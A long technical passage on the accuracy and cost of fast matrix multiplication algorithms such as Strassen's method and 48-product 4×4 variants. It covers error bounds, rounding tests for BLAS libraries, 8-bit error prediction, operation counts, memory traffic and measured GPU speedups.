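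The ranking depends on the norm used for the inputs. Strassen's method has the lowest exponent with the max-norm, and the 2026 version has the lowest with the 2-norm. In the 2-norm case, the 2026 version's exponent is 2.335 and Strassen's is 2.772 when the error is measured in the max-norm. The growth factor per 4×4 level is then 25.5 for the 2026 version and 6.828² ≈ 46.6 for Strassen's method. After five such levels, the 2026 version's factor is about 21 times smaller.

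This happens because the 2-norm gives less weight to sums of many entries. A row with m coefficients of 1 or −1 counts as m with the max-norm and as √m with the 2-norm. In Strassen's method, no sum of entries has more than two terms. The product M₁ falls from 4 to 2 when the norm changes, whereas (−a₁₃ + a₂₃ + a₃₃ + a₄₃)(b₁₂ + b₃₂) falls from 8 to 2.83. Over the whole algorithm, changing the norm reduces Strassen's 144 by a factor of 3.1 and the 2026 version's 148 by a factor of 5.8.

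The exponents in these two columns are not directly comparable, so the smaller ones for the 2-norm don't show that it gives better guarantees. An n×n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 has a max-norm of 1 but a 2-norm of n, so the factor ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ is 1 in the max-norm bound and n² in the 2-norm bound. For such matrices, the 2-norm bound on the 2026 version permits an error that grows as n^2.335 · n² = n^4.335, while the max-norm bound permits only n^3.605. Both bounds are valid, so the smaller one is the real guarantee. Strassen's method has a slightly lower exponent in the max-norm bound, 3.585.

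The 2-norm bound is better for matrices with a few large entries and many negligible ones. If A and B each have a single nonzero entry, the two norms are equal, so the bound with the lower exponent is tighter. Leaving constants aside, the 2026 version has the better guarantee when fewer than about n^1.25 of the n² entries are large. For n = 1,024, that is about 5,800 of the 1,048,576 entries.

Most matrices in practice aren't like that, but the 2-norm ranking may still describe typical errors better. If m numbers of similar size have random signs, their sum is usually closer to √m than to m times their typical size, and their 2-norm also grows like √m. In experiments by Dumas and colleagues, the measured errors follow the 2-norm ranking, but this is evidence about typical matrices and doesn't change the worst-case guarantee.

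### Worst cases, averages and the complex original

All the figures in the table are upper limits, so an algorithm with a higher limit can still be more accurate on a given pair of matrices. The limits are also hard to reach. For Strassen's growth to reach 12 in a single 2×2 multiplication with entries between −1 and 1, |a₁₁ + a₂₂|, |a₁₁ + a₁₂| and |a₁₂ − a₂₂| would all have to equal 2 in the calculation of c₁₁. The first two equal 2 only if a₂₂ and a₁₂ both equal a₁₁, which makes the third zero. The formula adds the three worst cases as if they could happen together. Rounding errors also differ in sign and partly cancel, but in the model every θ takes its worst value. Ballard and colleagues found even their tighter bounds pessimistic.

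In *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate the average error instead of the worst case, for the 8-bit numbers common in machine learning. They assume that the rounding errors are independent and average to zero. For each product, they multiply the squared 2-norms of its row of L, its row of R and its column of P, and they add up the results. In Strassen's method, M₁ gives 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 and each of the other six products gives 4, for a total of 32. The conventional method gives 8. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the total, so one level of Strassen's method doubles the typical error, compared with a factor of 3 in the worst case.

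They also prove that every exact 7-product algorithm with real coefficients has a total of at least 200/9, so under these assumptions every such algorithm increases the typical error by a factor of at least 5/3 per level. The same version of Strassen's method also minimises a sum that Dumas and colleagues had used to look for accurate variants. Dumas and colleagues had shown only that their best value was within 2.6 percent of the minimum.

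For 4×4 matrices, *Fast matrix multiplication* (2026) also assumes independent errors. At each level, the best version in the 48-product class multiplies the error from the smaller products by 2.83, and no change of basis can lower this factor. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because the 48 products share the entries of A and B, including any rounding errors already in them.

No published growth factor is for the complex algorithm that AlphaEvolve found. The values 288 and 148 are for two rational versions. Complex coefficients don't necessarily make an algorithm less accurate. When Dumas and colleagues gave Strassen's method complex coefficients by multiplying some entries by i or −i, every coefficient kept its absolute value, so the growth factor stayed at 12. The change of basis that made AlphaEvolve's algorithm rational also mixes entries, which can raise or lower the growth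 factor, so the original's could be above or below 288.

Anyone with the original coefficients can settle this by putting their absolute values into the formula for g(z). Complex arithmetic also introduces slightly more rounding error than real arithmetic, which Brent estimated as a loss of two or three bits of working precision. The newer version with 204 other operations, from *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, needs its own calculation because fewer operations don't guarantee a smaller growth factor. Winograd's variant, for example, saves three additions but raises the growth factor from 12 to 18.

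## Measuring rounding errors and choosing a more accurate version

The growth factor bounds the error an algorithm can produce, but the error on an actual pair of matrices is usually far smaller. Measuring it requires running the algorithm and comparing its answers with accurate ones. The measured error depends heavily on the matrices chosen, and the usual test matrices, which have random entries of similar size, are an easy test.

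### Setting up a test

A test of rounding error needs a reference result much more accurate than the one under test. Exact fractions work for small matrices, and conventional multiplication in higher precision is enough for larger ones. *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (Demmel, Henry and colleagues, 2026) checks double-precision programs against a conventional triple loop in 80-bit arithmetic, which keeps 11 more binary digits and so makes rounding errors about 2,000 times smaller. Both programs need exactly the same inputs. If the test creates matrix entries in high precision and rounds them only for the program under test, the measured error also includes the error from rounding the inputs.

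The number of recursion levels should vary while n stays fixed. If both grow, the error from recursion can't be separated from the error from longer sums. A run with zero levels gives the conventional algorithm's error as a baseline.

Two figures are worth reporting. The first is the largest error in C, divided by ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ · ε. The second is the largest result of dividing the error in each entry cᵢⱼ by (|aᵢ₁||b₁ⱼ| + … + |aᵢₙ||bₙⱼ|) · ε. The second figure never exceeds about n for conventional multiplication, but it can exceed n by many orders of magnitude for a fast algorithm.

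Repeating the test in higher precision also helps, because rounding errors shrink with ε but the error from a wrong coefficient does not. Xie and colleagues found such a mistake in their own 8-bit experiments, where Winograd's variant had about four times the error that their simulation predicted. Their code took the table of sums of entries of A from one version of the algorithm and the other two tables from a rescaled version. Two rows were off by factors of √2 and 1/√2, so the program ran an algorithm that violated the Brent equations by up to 0.41. This looked like poor accuracy in 8-bit arithmetic, where errors of several percent are normal, but it would have been obvious in double precision.

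### How a small entry can lose all its digits

Let s be 2⁻³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and consider

```
A = | s  2s |     B = | 5s  6 |     AB = | 19s²  22s |
    | 3   4 |         | 7s  8 |          | 43s   50  |
```

With s = 1, Strassen's method multiplies these matrices without any error, because every intermediate result is a small whole number. With s = 2⁻³⁰, the products for the top left entry are

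```
M₁ = (s + 4)(5s + 8)  =  32 + 28s + 5s²
M₄ = 4(7s − 5s)       =  8s
M₅ = (s + 2s) · 8     =  24s
M₇ = (2s − 4)(7s + 8) = −32 − 12s + 14s²
```

Double-precision numbers just above 32 are about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart, and s² is only 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the computer drops 5s² from M₁ and 14s² from M₇. The correct value of M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇ is the sum of these two terms, 19s², or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Without them, the computer gets 32 + 28s + 8s − 24s − 32 − 12s, which is exactly 0. The other three entries are exactly correct.

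In the test of this result, the largest error relative to ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ · ε is about 0.005, which is excellent. But the largest error measured entry by entry is 9 × 10¹⁵, the value for an answer with no correct digits.

Normally distributed entries almost never produce this situation, because it requires a whole row of A and a whole column of B to be much smaller than the rest. It can easily happen in real data, for example when one column records lengths in metres and another in kilometres or nanometres. A benchmark that uses random matrices and reports only the largest error misses the problem, because the inputs rarely trigger it and the largest error would not show it if they did.

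### Grading a library from the outside

Most numerical software multiplies matrices by calling the BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), a standard set of routines that chip makers and others supply in their own versions. Many versions are proprietary, so users can't look up the algorithm and calculate its growth factor. It may be a fast algorithm like Strassen's, or an emulation that splits double-precision numbers into short integers to use the fast low-precision units built for machine learning.

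Demmel and colleagues therefore propose to grade a library by the kind of error bound it satisfies. In each case the error in cᵢⱼ may be at most ε times a slowly growing function of n times the quantity in the second column:

| Grade | Quantity that limits the error in cᵢⱼ | Value for c₁₁ in the example | Typical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | \|aᵢ₁\|\|b₁ⱼ\| + … + \|aᵢₙ\|\|bₙⱼ\| | 19s² | Conventional floating point |
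| B | Largest entry in row i of A times largest entry in column j of B | 14s² | Emulation with integers |
| C | ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ | 32 | Strassen's method |

Strassen's error of 19s² in the example is more than 10¹⁵ times too large for an A or a B, but well within the limit for a C.

The tests have to work even on programs written to pass them, including programs nobody has read. Demmel and colleagues describe a recent open competition for the fastest code for a standard matrix factorisation, which drew 15,000 submissions. One entrant, whose program was among the fastest, admitted to having read neither the specification nor the code, which a language model had written. Some leading entries crashed on any problem size not in the published test.

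One series of tests uses matrices in which some rows of A and columns of B are arranged so that the column has a zero wherever the row has a nonzero entry. The corresponding entry of C is then a sum of zeros, which a conventional program gets exactly right. Strassen's method gets zero only if its rounding errors happen to cancel, and on 32×32 matrices it got 15 of 16 such entries wrong. A program can pass this test without being accurate by scaling its inputs and replacing very small results with zero, and one that did so got all 16 right. To catch this, the next test makes the correct value about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in half of the 16 places, with entries of about 2⁵⁰⁰ nearby. The program that had passed the first test this way got 8 wrong, as did two emulation programs.

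Another series uses entries ranging from 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰⁰, shifted around so that every row and every column contains the same range of sizes. Scaling then has nothing to even out. The idea already works for 2×2 matrices:

```
A = | 1  s |     B = | s  1 |     AB = | 2s      1 + s² |
    | s  1 |         | 1  s |          | 1 + s²  2s     |
```

For s = 2⁻⁶⁰, Strassen's method returns 0 for the top left entry instead of 2s. Scaling by the largest entry changes nothing, because the largest entry in every row and column is already 1. Multiplying rows and columns by other constants can't make the four entries of A similar in size either, because it never changes the ratio a₁₁a₂₂/(a₁₂a₂₁), which is 1/s².

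To separate a grade of B from a grade of C, the test gives the rows of matrix A and the columns of matrix B very different scales, as in the example with 19s². A further test can reveal what kind of algorithm a program uses. It reorders the columns of A and the rows of B in the same way, which leaves the exact product unchanged. The relative change in the computed product was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a conventional program, while the result of Strassen's method changed catastrophically. The emulations' results didn't change at all, because they add integers exactly.

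Demmel and colleagues ran the tests on square matrices of sizes 32 to 1,024. The production libraries Netlib BLAS, BLIS, OpenBLAS, Intel's oneMKL and Nvidia's cuBLAS all received an A. Emulation was switched on in cuBLAS, but cuBLAS checks the range of its inputs and switches to ordinary double precision when the range is too wide. When the researchers gave it a false range, the large errors of emulation appeared. Two research versions of emulation received a B, and a plain implementation of Strassen's method received a C.

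When all the entries were of similar size, however, Strassen's errors stayed below the limit for an A in the tests with shifted entries and exceeded it only in the test with hidden zeros. This is good evidence that a benchmark on well-scaled matrices is a poor guide to an algorithm's grade.

A grade covers only the sizes and hardware tested, since a library may switch algorithms for larger matrices. How much the grade matters depends on what the program does next. A C is enough for the standard error analysis of solving linear equations, which measures errors relative to the whole matrix. Demmel and colleagues prove a stronger result for Cholesky factorisation, a method for symmetric positive definite systems. If the multiplication and the related triangular solver earn an A or a B, the error does not depend on how badly scaled the rows and columns are, but this protection is lost with a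 C.

### How Dumas and colleagues found the more accurate 48

Dumas and colleagues look for accurate versions of an algorithm by changing its basis. They minimise a smooth quantity, γ₂, because absolute values and maxima give the max-norm growth factor sharp corners where a numerical optimiser gets stuck. γ₂ is the same sum of products of lengths (2-norms) as the weight W that helps to expose approximate algorithms. In Strassen's method, M₁ contributes √2 · √2 · √2 ≈ 2.83 and each of the other six products contributes 2, so γ₂ is about 14.83.

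For 4×4 matrices, the three matrices U, V and W that define a change of basis have 48 entries in total. Multiplying any of them by a nonzero constant does not change γ₂, and neither does applying an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection), because it preserves lengths. Any invertible matrix is an orthogonal matrix times an upper triangular one, so the search only needs to cover upper triangular matrices with determinant 1. Each of these has nine unknowns, which reduces the total to 27.

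Dumas and colleagues (2026) use this minimisation to lower γ₂ for the rational 48-product algorithm from about 210.5 to 154.5, which they report as the lowest value any change of basis can reach. The minimum fixes the lengths but not the individual coefficients, since every orthogonal transformation of the result has the same γ₂. They therefore search for versions with many zeros by taking a random walk through reflections of the form I − 2uuᵀ, where u is a unit column vector.

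For example, if u has four entries of 1/2, the reflection has 1/2 on its diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. It turns the coefficients (1, 1, 1, −1) into (0, 0, 0, −2). The length stays 2, but this removes three additions and reduces the sum of absolute values from 4 to 2. A reflection can therefore also reduce the max-norm growth factor, which depends on such sums. The final version has a max-norm growth factor of 148, down from 288, but needs about a fifth more arithmetic than the earlier rational version.

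The tests used matrices with normally distributed entries and measured the largest error in C. If the inputs are measured in the max-norm, the growth factors predict that Strassen's method will be the most accurate; if they are measured in the 2-norm, the growth factors predict that the 2026 version will be. The measured order matched the 2-norm prediction, and the 2026 version was almost always the most accurate.

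Earlier tests of the 2×2 variants gave similar results. Dumas and colleagues compared the variants' outputs with the exact product, using normally distributed entries and entries spread evenly between −1 and 1. On the normally distributed entries, the best variant had about a tenth of Strassen's error and a hundredth of Winograd's, and its error was close to that of conventional multiplication.

All of these inputs have random signs and similar sizes, and improving an algorithm for such inputs can make its worst case much worse. The best 2×2 variant contains √3, so Dumas and colleagues also built one whose coefficients are powers of 2. Its γ₂ of 12.20 is almost as good as the optimum of 12.07, but its max-norm growth factor is 40, compared with 12 for Strassen's method, so its worst-case guarantee is more than three times weaker at every level of recursion.

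### Eight-bit arithmetic and the functional Φ

Rounding matters most in the 8-bit formats (fp8) that many language models now use. The format in the study by Xie and colleagues keeps only four significant binary digits, so a single rounding can change a number by about 6 percent. Each block of entries shares a scale factor, chosen from its largest entry, to make the best use of the format's narrow range. A fast algorithm forms its sums of entries in higher precision, then rounds the sums to 8 bits and multiplies them.

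Xie and colleagues predict the average error from a single number, Φ, which is like γ₂ except that each product's term is squared before adding:

Φ = Σᵣ ‖L(r)‖² · ‖R(r)‖² · ‖P(r)‖².

This is the total that comes to 8 for conventional 2×2 multiplication and 32 for Strassen's method.

The formula for the error follows from looking at one product, xy. If rounding changes x by e and y by f, the product changes by about ey + xf. Suppose that each rounding error has a typical relative size σ, averages to zero, and is independent of the entries and of all other rounding errors. Suppose also that the entries themselves are independent and average to zero. The average squares of ey and xf are then both proportional to σ²‖L(r)‖²‖R(r)‖², and the column of P spreads this over the output with a weight of ‖P(r)‖². Because the errors are independent, their squares add up without cross terms. For an m×k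 matrix times a k×n matrix,

average squared error / average squared size of C ≈ 2σ²Φ / (mkn).

For 2×2 matrices, mkn is 8, so Φ/(mkn) is 1 for the conventional method and 4 for Strassen's. The typical error grows by the square root of this ratio, so it doubles with each level of Strassen's method.

In the version that reaches the minimum of 200/9, about 22.2, all three vectors of one product have a squared length of 2, and those of the other six have a squared length of 4/3, so Φ = 2³ + 6 · (4/3)³ = 200/9. To prove that no version has a lower Φ, Xie and colleagues follow Φ along paths that steadily stretch some directions and shrink others. Along such a path, each squared length is a sum of terms like c·e^(kt) with c ≥ 0, and so is Φ. Such a sum is convex, so a point where Φ is stationary in every direction must be the overall minimum. Exact algebra confirms that the version with 200/9 is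 stationary. Since every exact 7-product algorithm is a change of basis of Strassen's, the minimum applies to all of them with real coefficients.

The typical error grows by a factor of at least 5/3 per level, which is the square root of (200/9)/8, so it grows by at least 25/9 over two levels. This lower bound is a theorem about Φ, and it applies to errors on a real chip only as far as the assumptions about noise hold.

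To test them, Xie and colleagues took 2,352 matrix multiplications from five language models and ran them with real 8-bit code. The version with the lowest Φ had a smaller error than Strassen's original in 98.4 percent of cases, with the five models weighted equally. The typical reduction was 14.8 percent, close to the 16.7 percent that Φ predicts. They also chose three pairs of algorithms for which Φ and γ₂ predict opposite orders, and the errors matched the order predicted by Φ in 86 percent of the clearly separated cases. The formula was worse at ranking versions with nearly equal Φ, and it failed a test of this that they had specified in advance.

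They then ran two whole language models of about 70 billion parameters on 32 passages of text. They measured excess loss, which is how much worse a model predicts the next piece of text than it does without 8-bit rounding. Replacing Strassen's original method with the best version reduced excess loss by 55.0 percent in Qwen2.5-72B, from 0.108 to 0.049, and by 10.2 percent in Llama-3.3-70B, from 0.135 to 0.122. The Llama result is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.0501). Both percentages are improvements over Strassen's method, so they don't show that the fast algorithm is as accurate as conventional 8-bit multiplication.

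The prediction fails for some inputs. On matrices with only 1 and −1 as entries, Strassen's original was the most accurate in all six tests. Its sums of two entries are −2, 0 or 2, which the scaled 8-bit format stores exactly, whereas the version with the lowest Φ multiplies entries by numbers such as 1/√3.

Machine-found algorithms can have a much larger Φ than Strassen's method. A 49-product algorithm for 4×4 matrices from AlphaTensor's published collection has Φ = 3,016, compared with 32² = 1,024 for Strassen's method applied twice. In a simulation of 8-bit arithmetic, the 49-product algorithm had a relative error of 25 percent, seven times that of conventional multiplication. A change of basis halved the error without adding multiplications. The same kind of change reduced the error for all 20 AlphaTensor algorithms in the study, by factors from 1.14 to 2.0.

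### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it costs | What it can't cure |
|---|---|---|
| Change of basis | One search in advance, and often more additions | Loss of entries much smaller than the rest |
| Scaling the inputs | A number of operations proportional to n² | Large and small entries mixed within every row and column |
| Fewer recursion levels | A third more multiplications for each 4×4 level removed | Loss of small entries, as long as one level remains |
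| Higher precision | Slower arithmetic and more memory | The same loss when the range of sizes is wider |

A change of basis is the natural remedy when the matrices are well scaled but the typical error is too large. The search for a better basis needs to happen only once, and every user of the algorithm benefits. Changing the basis doesn't help with small entries, because every version still uses fewer than n³ products and so can't satisfy the componentwise bound.

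Scaling is the repair that takes the least work for the example with 19s². Multiplying the first row of A and the first column of B by 2³⁰ makes every entry in both matrices a whole number. Strassen's method then gives 19 exactly, and multiplying by 2⁻⁶⁰ restores the correct answer. Multiplying by a power of 2 causes no rounding unless the result falls outside the range the computer can store. Scaling the rows of A and the columns of B can raise Strassen's method from a C to a B. In the tests by Demmel and colleagues, it reduced one error figure from 4.5 × 10²⁸³ to 1,200, just above the limit of 1,024 for a B.

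Scaling the columns of A and the matching rows of B in opposite directions can also prevent overflow, which is a separate problem from rounding error. In one test, Strassen's method added very large entries that a conventional program would have multiplied only by very small ones. The products exceeded the largest number the computer can store, so it recorded them as infinity. Subtracting one infinity from another then made every entry of the output NaN ("not a number"). A program can alternate the two kinds of scaling, but neither helps with the matrices that have 1 and s in every row and column.

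Removing recursion levels quickly improves the worst-case guarantee, by a factor of about 9 for each 4×4 level in the 2026 version. But the example with 19s² loses all the digits of one entry even with a single level of Strassen's method.

Higher precision reduces every rounding error in proportion, and 113-bit arithmetic gives the exact result for the same example. But with s = 2⁻⁶⁰ instead of 2⁻³⁰, the top left entry is zero again. If small entries matter and the range of the inputs is unknown, a program can check the inputs first, as cuBLAS does for emulation, and use conventional multiplication whenever their range is too wide for the fast method.

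## Counting additions, memory traffic and running time

The more accurate version of the 48-product algorithm needs about a fifth more arithmetic than the version before it, although both use 48 multiplications. Finding out whether either version saves time requires counting the additions and the data they move, then timing it against a good conventional program.

### How additions enter the cost

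Dumas and colleagues publish the accurate version as a straight-line program, a list of single operations in which later lines reuse earlier results. One level of recursion takes 80 additions and 4 doublings to form the sums of entries of A, and 68 additions and 8 halvings to form those of B. Assembling C takes another 108 additions and 16 divisions by 4. The total is 256 additions and 28 scalings, or 284 operations besides the 48 products.

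By Brent's formula, k levels cost 284 · (48ᵏ − 16ᵏ)/(48 − 16) of these operations on top of 48ᵏ multiplications. For n = 4ᵏ, the total is

(1 + 284/32) · n^2.7925 − (284/32) · n² = 9.875 · n^2.7925 − 8.875 · n².

The leading constant is 9.875, the number in front of the highest power. Multiplying from the definition takes n³ multiplications and n³ − n² additions, so its leading term is 2n³. The two leading terms are equal when n^0.2075 = 9.875/2, or n ≈ 2,200.

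The constant depends on the program as much as on the algorithm. A program that computed every sum in the first rational version separately would need 1,216 operations per level, and the constant would be 39. By sharing partial sums, Dumas and colleagues reduce this to 315 operations and a constant of 10.84. Their paper on the accurate version gives 230 operations and a constant of 8.19 for the same algorithm, presumably from a different program. The later version with 204 other operations has a constant of 1 + 204/32 = 7.375. A quoted constant is therefore hard to interpret without the program it was counted from.

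### Alternative bases

A recursive algorithm forms the same kinds of sums inside every product at every level. An alternative basis moves part of this work out of the recursion. The program converts A and B to the new basis once, multiplies them entirely in that basis and converts the answer back.

Elaye Karstadt and Oded Schwartz introduced the idea in 2017 and lowered the constant for 2×2 blocks to 5. One can check that number on Winograd's variant of Strassen's method. Before the recursion starts, replace a₂₁ by u = a₂₁ + a₂₂ − a₁₁ and b₁₂ by v = b₁₁ − b₁₂ + b₂₂. The seven products are then:

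```
P₁ = a₁₁ b₁₁
P₂ = a₁₂ b₂₁
P₃ = (a₁₂ − u) b₂₂
P₄ = a₂₂ (v − b₂₁)
P₅ = (a₁₁ + u)(b₂₂ − v)
P₆ = u v
P₇ = (a₂₂ − u)(v − b₁₁)
```

The recursion returns four combinations of them:

```
d₁ = P₁ + P₂
d₂ = P₃ − P₇
d₃ = P₄ + P₅
w  = P₁ + P₅ + P₆ + P₇
```

The final conversion gives c₁₁ = d₁, c₁₂ = w + d₂, c₂₁ = w − d₃ and c₂₂ = w. Expanding the products confirms all four entries. For example, c₁₁ = P₁ + P₂ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁.

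The products contain six additions and the four combinations another six, so each level needs 12 additions instead of Winograd's 15. The leading constant is therefore 1 + 12/(7 − 4) = 5, as Karstadt and Schwartz found. Converting A, B and C takes 1.5n² additions for each of the log₂ n levels, which is small next to n^2.807.

Dumas and colleagues apply the same idea to the 48 products. Their conversion turns the 16 blocks of A into 47 of the 48 sums that the algorithm needs, and the last sum takes two additions. B and the output also need two additions each, so six remain at each level. Because every matrix now splits into 47 blocks instead of 16, the recursion takes 6 · (48ᵏ − 47ᵏ)/(48 − 47) additions, and the leading constant is 1 + 6 = 7.

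### Break-even sizes

With a constant of 7, the leading term falls below 2n³ at n ≈ 420. But the conversion to 47 blocks is expensive. It takes 281 operations per level, or 281 · (47ᵏ − 16ᵏ)/31 in total, and the full count is

7 · 48ᵏ + 3.06 · 47ᵏ − 9.06 · 16ᵏ.

In the usual notation the middle term disappears, because 47ᵏ grows more slowly than 48ᵏ. After five levels, however, it is still 90 percent as large. Including it changes the comparison a great deal:

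| Comparison | Break-even from leading terms | Break-even from all terms |
|---|---|---|
| 48 products (constant 9.875) against the definition | 2,200 | 2,180 |
| 48 products in an alternative basis (7) against the definition | 420 | 2,030 |
| 48 products in an alternative basis (7) against 2×2 blocks in an alternative basis (5) | 6.7 billion | about 2 × 10¹⁶ |

For n = 1,024, the definition takes 2.15 billion operations, the ordinary 48-product program 2.51 billion and its alternative-basis version 2.48 billion. Both programs take more operations than the definition. The leading term alone gives 1.78 billion for the alternative-basis version. The alternative basis saves about 1 percent at this size, although the constants 9.875 and 7 suggest 29 percent.

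A lower leading constant can make little practical difference. The version with 204 other operations has a leading constant of 7.375, compared with 7 for the alternative-basis version, but it has no middle term. The alternative-basis version needs fewer operations only after 100 levels of recursion, when n is about 10⁶⁰.

All these counts assume that the recursion goes down to single numbers, which is a poor way to use a fast algorithm. Suppose instead that a program applies the accurate 48-product version once and multiplies the blocks from the definition. The 48 products of size n/4 and the 284 block operations cost

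48 · (2(n/4)³ − (n/4)²) + 284 · (n/4)² = 1.5n³ + 14.75n².

This is less than 2n³ − n² when n is greater than 31.5. For a single level of Strassen's method, the same calculation gives a threshold of 15. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) reaches the same result by comparing operation counts. It finds that Strassen's method needs fewer operations than the standard method from n = 16, and Winograd's variant from n = 13.

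A program should therefore stop splitting once the blocks are that small. For n = 1,024, three levels of the accurate version, down to blocks of size 16, take 1.12 billion operations. That is less than half as many as the full recursion and 48 percent fewer than the definition. Winograd's variant also drops, to 1.05 billion, if it stops at blocks of size 8.

Early stopping also lowers the crossover with alternative-basis Strassen. When each method stops at its best block size, the crossover falls from n = 2 × 10¹⁶ to about 3 million for the accurate version, and is about 40,000 for the version with 204 operations. In practice programs stop much earlier, at blocks of several hundred or several thousand, because optimised libraries are slow on tiny matrices. With such large blocks the additions hardly affect the operation count, so one 4×4 level saves almost 25 percent of the arithmetic, compared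 with 23.4 percent for two levels of Strassen's method.

### How much data has to move

An operation count leaves out the movement of numbers into and out of the processor. A more realistic two-level memory model has a fast memory that holds M numbers (called words) and an unlimited slow memory. The processor can calculate only with words in the fast memory. The memory traffic W is the number of words that move between the two memories.

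The conventional method can reduce its traffic by working on blocks of size b, chosen so that one block from each of A, B and C fits in fast memory. There are (n/b)³ block multiplications, and each reads about 2b² words, so the total is about 2n³/b. Since 3b² can't exceed M, b is at most √(M/3). Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung proved in 1981 that no reordering of the conventional method does better than this by more than a constant factor:

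W ≥ c · n³/√M,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or M.

Grey Ballard, James Demmel, Olga Holtz and Oded Schwartz proved the corresponding bound for Strassen's method in 2011:

W ≥ c · (n/√M)^ω₀ · M.

Here ω₀ is the exponent of the particular algorithm, log₂ 7 for Strassen's method, and c may be a different constant. The proof also covers other recursive algorithms that meet a technical condition on how they combine their products, provided the program doesn't compute any intermediate result twice. The formula corresponds to a recursion that splits the matrices until the blocks have size √M and fit in fast memory. This produces (n/√M)^ω₀ block products, each of which requires moving about M words. Setting ω₀ = 3 gives the conventional bound.

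For example, suppose M is 1,048,576 words, so that √M = 1,024, and n is 16,384. Ignoring constants, the conventional method moves 16³M = 4,096M words and Strassen's method moves 7⁴M = 2,401M. With an exponent of log₄ 48, the formula gives 48²M = 2,304M. In principle, fast algorithms therefore need less memory traffic as well as less arithmetic.

But Strassen's method and the 48-product algorithm reduce arithmetic by a larger factor than they reduce memory traffic. Again ignoring constants, the conventional method does 1,024 multiplications per word of traffic, Strassen's does 269 and the 48-product algorithm does 243. The conventional method is therefore particularly well suited to processors that can do many operations in the time it takes to fetch a word.

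### One level of recursion on a real chip

The bounds describe the best possible program. A simple program does much worse because it makes a separate pass through slow memory for each block addition.

In one level of the accurate version, each of the 256 additions reads two blocks of n²/16 entries and writes one, so together they move 256 · 3 · n²/16 = 48n² words. Separate passes for the 28 scalings would add 3.5n² words, but a program can usually do a scaling during an addition. In return, replacing 64 block products with 48 saves 0.5n³ operations.

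Let F be the number of operations the processor can do per second and β the number of words it can move per second. The saving is worth more than the extra traffic if

0.5n³/F > 48n²/β, or n > 96 · F/β.

According to *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's H20 graphics processor can do 148 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers and move 4 trillion bytes per second. At two bytes per word, F/β is 74, so the 48-product algorithm starts to save time at about n = 7,100. Counting an addition as one operation is misleading, because the H20 could do 222 operations in the time a separate addition takes to move its three words.

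The usual remedy is kernel fusion, in which one kernel does several steps while the data is still on the chip. The system that Zhu and colleagues built loads each entry of A once, along with the entries in the same position in the other blocks, and forms all the required sums before writing any of them back. For 4×4 blocks and 48 products, this means reading n² words for A and writing 48 · n²/16 = 3n², a total of 4n². B also takes 4n², as does the output, which requires reading 3n² words of products and writing n². Total traffic drops from 48n² to 12n² words.

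A further fusion adds each product to the output as soon as the chip has computed it, so the products never go to slow memory and only the n² words of C remain. Applied to square matrices on the H20, the calculation gives:

| Implementation | 48 products: extra traffic | 48 products: pays from | Strassen, one level: extra traffic | Strassen, one level: pays from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate additions | 48n² | 7,100 | 13.5n² | 4,000 |
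| Each input read once | 12n² | 1,780 | 8.25n² | 2,440 |
| Products added on the chip | 9n² | 1,330 | 6.5n² | 1,920 |

Without fusion, the 4×4 algorithm needs larger matrices than Strassen's method before it saves time. With fusion, it can save time on smaller matrices than Strassen's method can, because it saves twice as much arithmetic per level for less than one and a half times the memory traffic. These predictions are optimistic because they assume that the block products run at full speed and that the chip has room for 16 inputs and 48 sums at every position it is working on.

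Whether Strassen's method saves time also depends on the shape of the matrices. A language model typically multiplies a matrix with one row per piece of text by a large square matrix of weights. With 4,096 × 4,096 weights and products added on the chip, Strassen's method saves time on the H20 only above about 1,100 rows, according to the inequality of Zhu and colleagues. With fewer rows, most of the extra time goes into forming sums of weights. But the weights don't change between calls, so a program can form these sums once and store them. This greatly lowers the minimum number of rows, but the weights then take 75 percent more memory. For the 48-product algorithm, the stored sums would take three times the original space.

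Reducing the arithmetic does not help if memory traffic already limits conventional multiplication, as it does for square matrices on the H20 up to about n = 110.

### AlphaTensor's measurements

When Fawzi and colleagues rewarded AlphaTensor for measured speed, they applied each 4×4 algorithm only once. At n = 8,192, this leaves blocks of size 2,048, which the standard library multiplies efficiently. They reported the median of 200 timed runs, with a standard deviation below 0.4 percentage points, so the gains aren't due to noise.

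Accounts differ on the size of those gains. *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, an explanatory article about the work, gives 8.5 percent for the V100 and 10.3 percent for the TPU. DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* by Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), gives 10 to 20 percent. The research paper may explain the difference, since Fawzi and colleagues also tested matrices larger than the one used in the search and found gains there too.

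The algorithms use 49 block products instead of 64, so they would run in 76.6 percent of the standard time if nothing else took any time. The 8.5 percent speedup on the V100 means that the program took 92.2 percent of the standard time. The time saved was therefore only about a third of the theoretical saving, even though the search had optimised the algorithm for that chip.

### Other implementations on processors and graphics chips

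The 2025 paper on hardware for Strassen's method also lists the matrix sizes at which earlier implementations on ordinary processors and graphics chips began to beat conventional multiplication: 896, 1,000, 1,006, 1,536, 5,000, 16,384 and 20,000. Counting operations alone would suggest a gain from n = 16. The paper attributes the difference to the extra reading and writing of intermediate matrices, but this is probably not the only cause, since the machines and the conventional programs also differed. The range is too wide for any one of these numbers to be quoted as the break-even size.

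The measurements by Zhu and colleagues are the most extensive of the recent ones. They took 960 matrix shapes from two language models and a video model. For each shape, their program predicts whether one of AlphaTensor's published algorithms, or Strassen's, will save time, and uses the conventional method if none will. The table shows how much faster it ran than the best conventional library in the comparison:

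| Hardware and number format | Gain over all shapes | Gain where the program chose a fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, 8-bit | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Nvidia H20, 16-bit | 7.5% | 11.1% |
| Nvidia A100, 32-bit | 11.8% | 17.0% |
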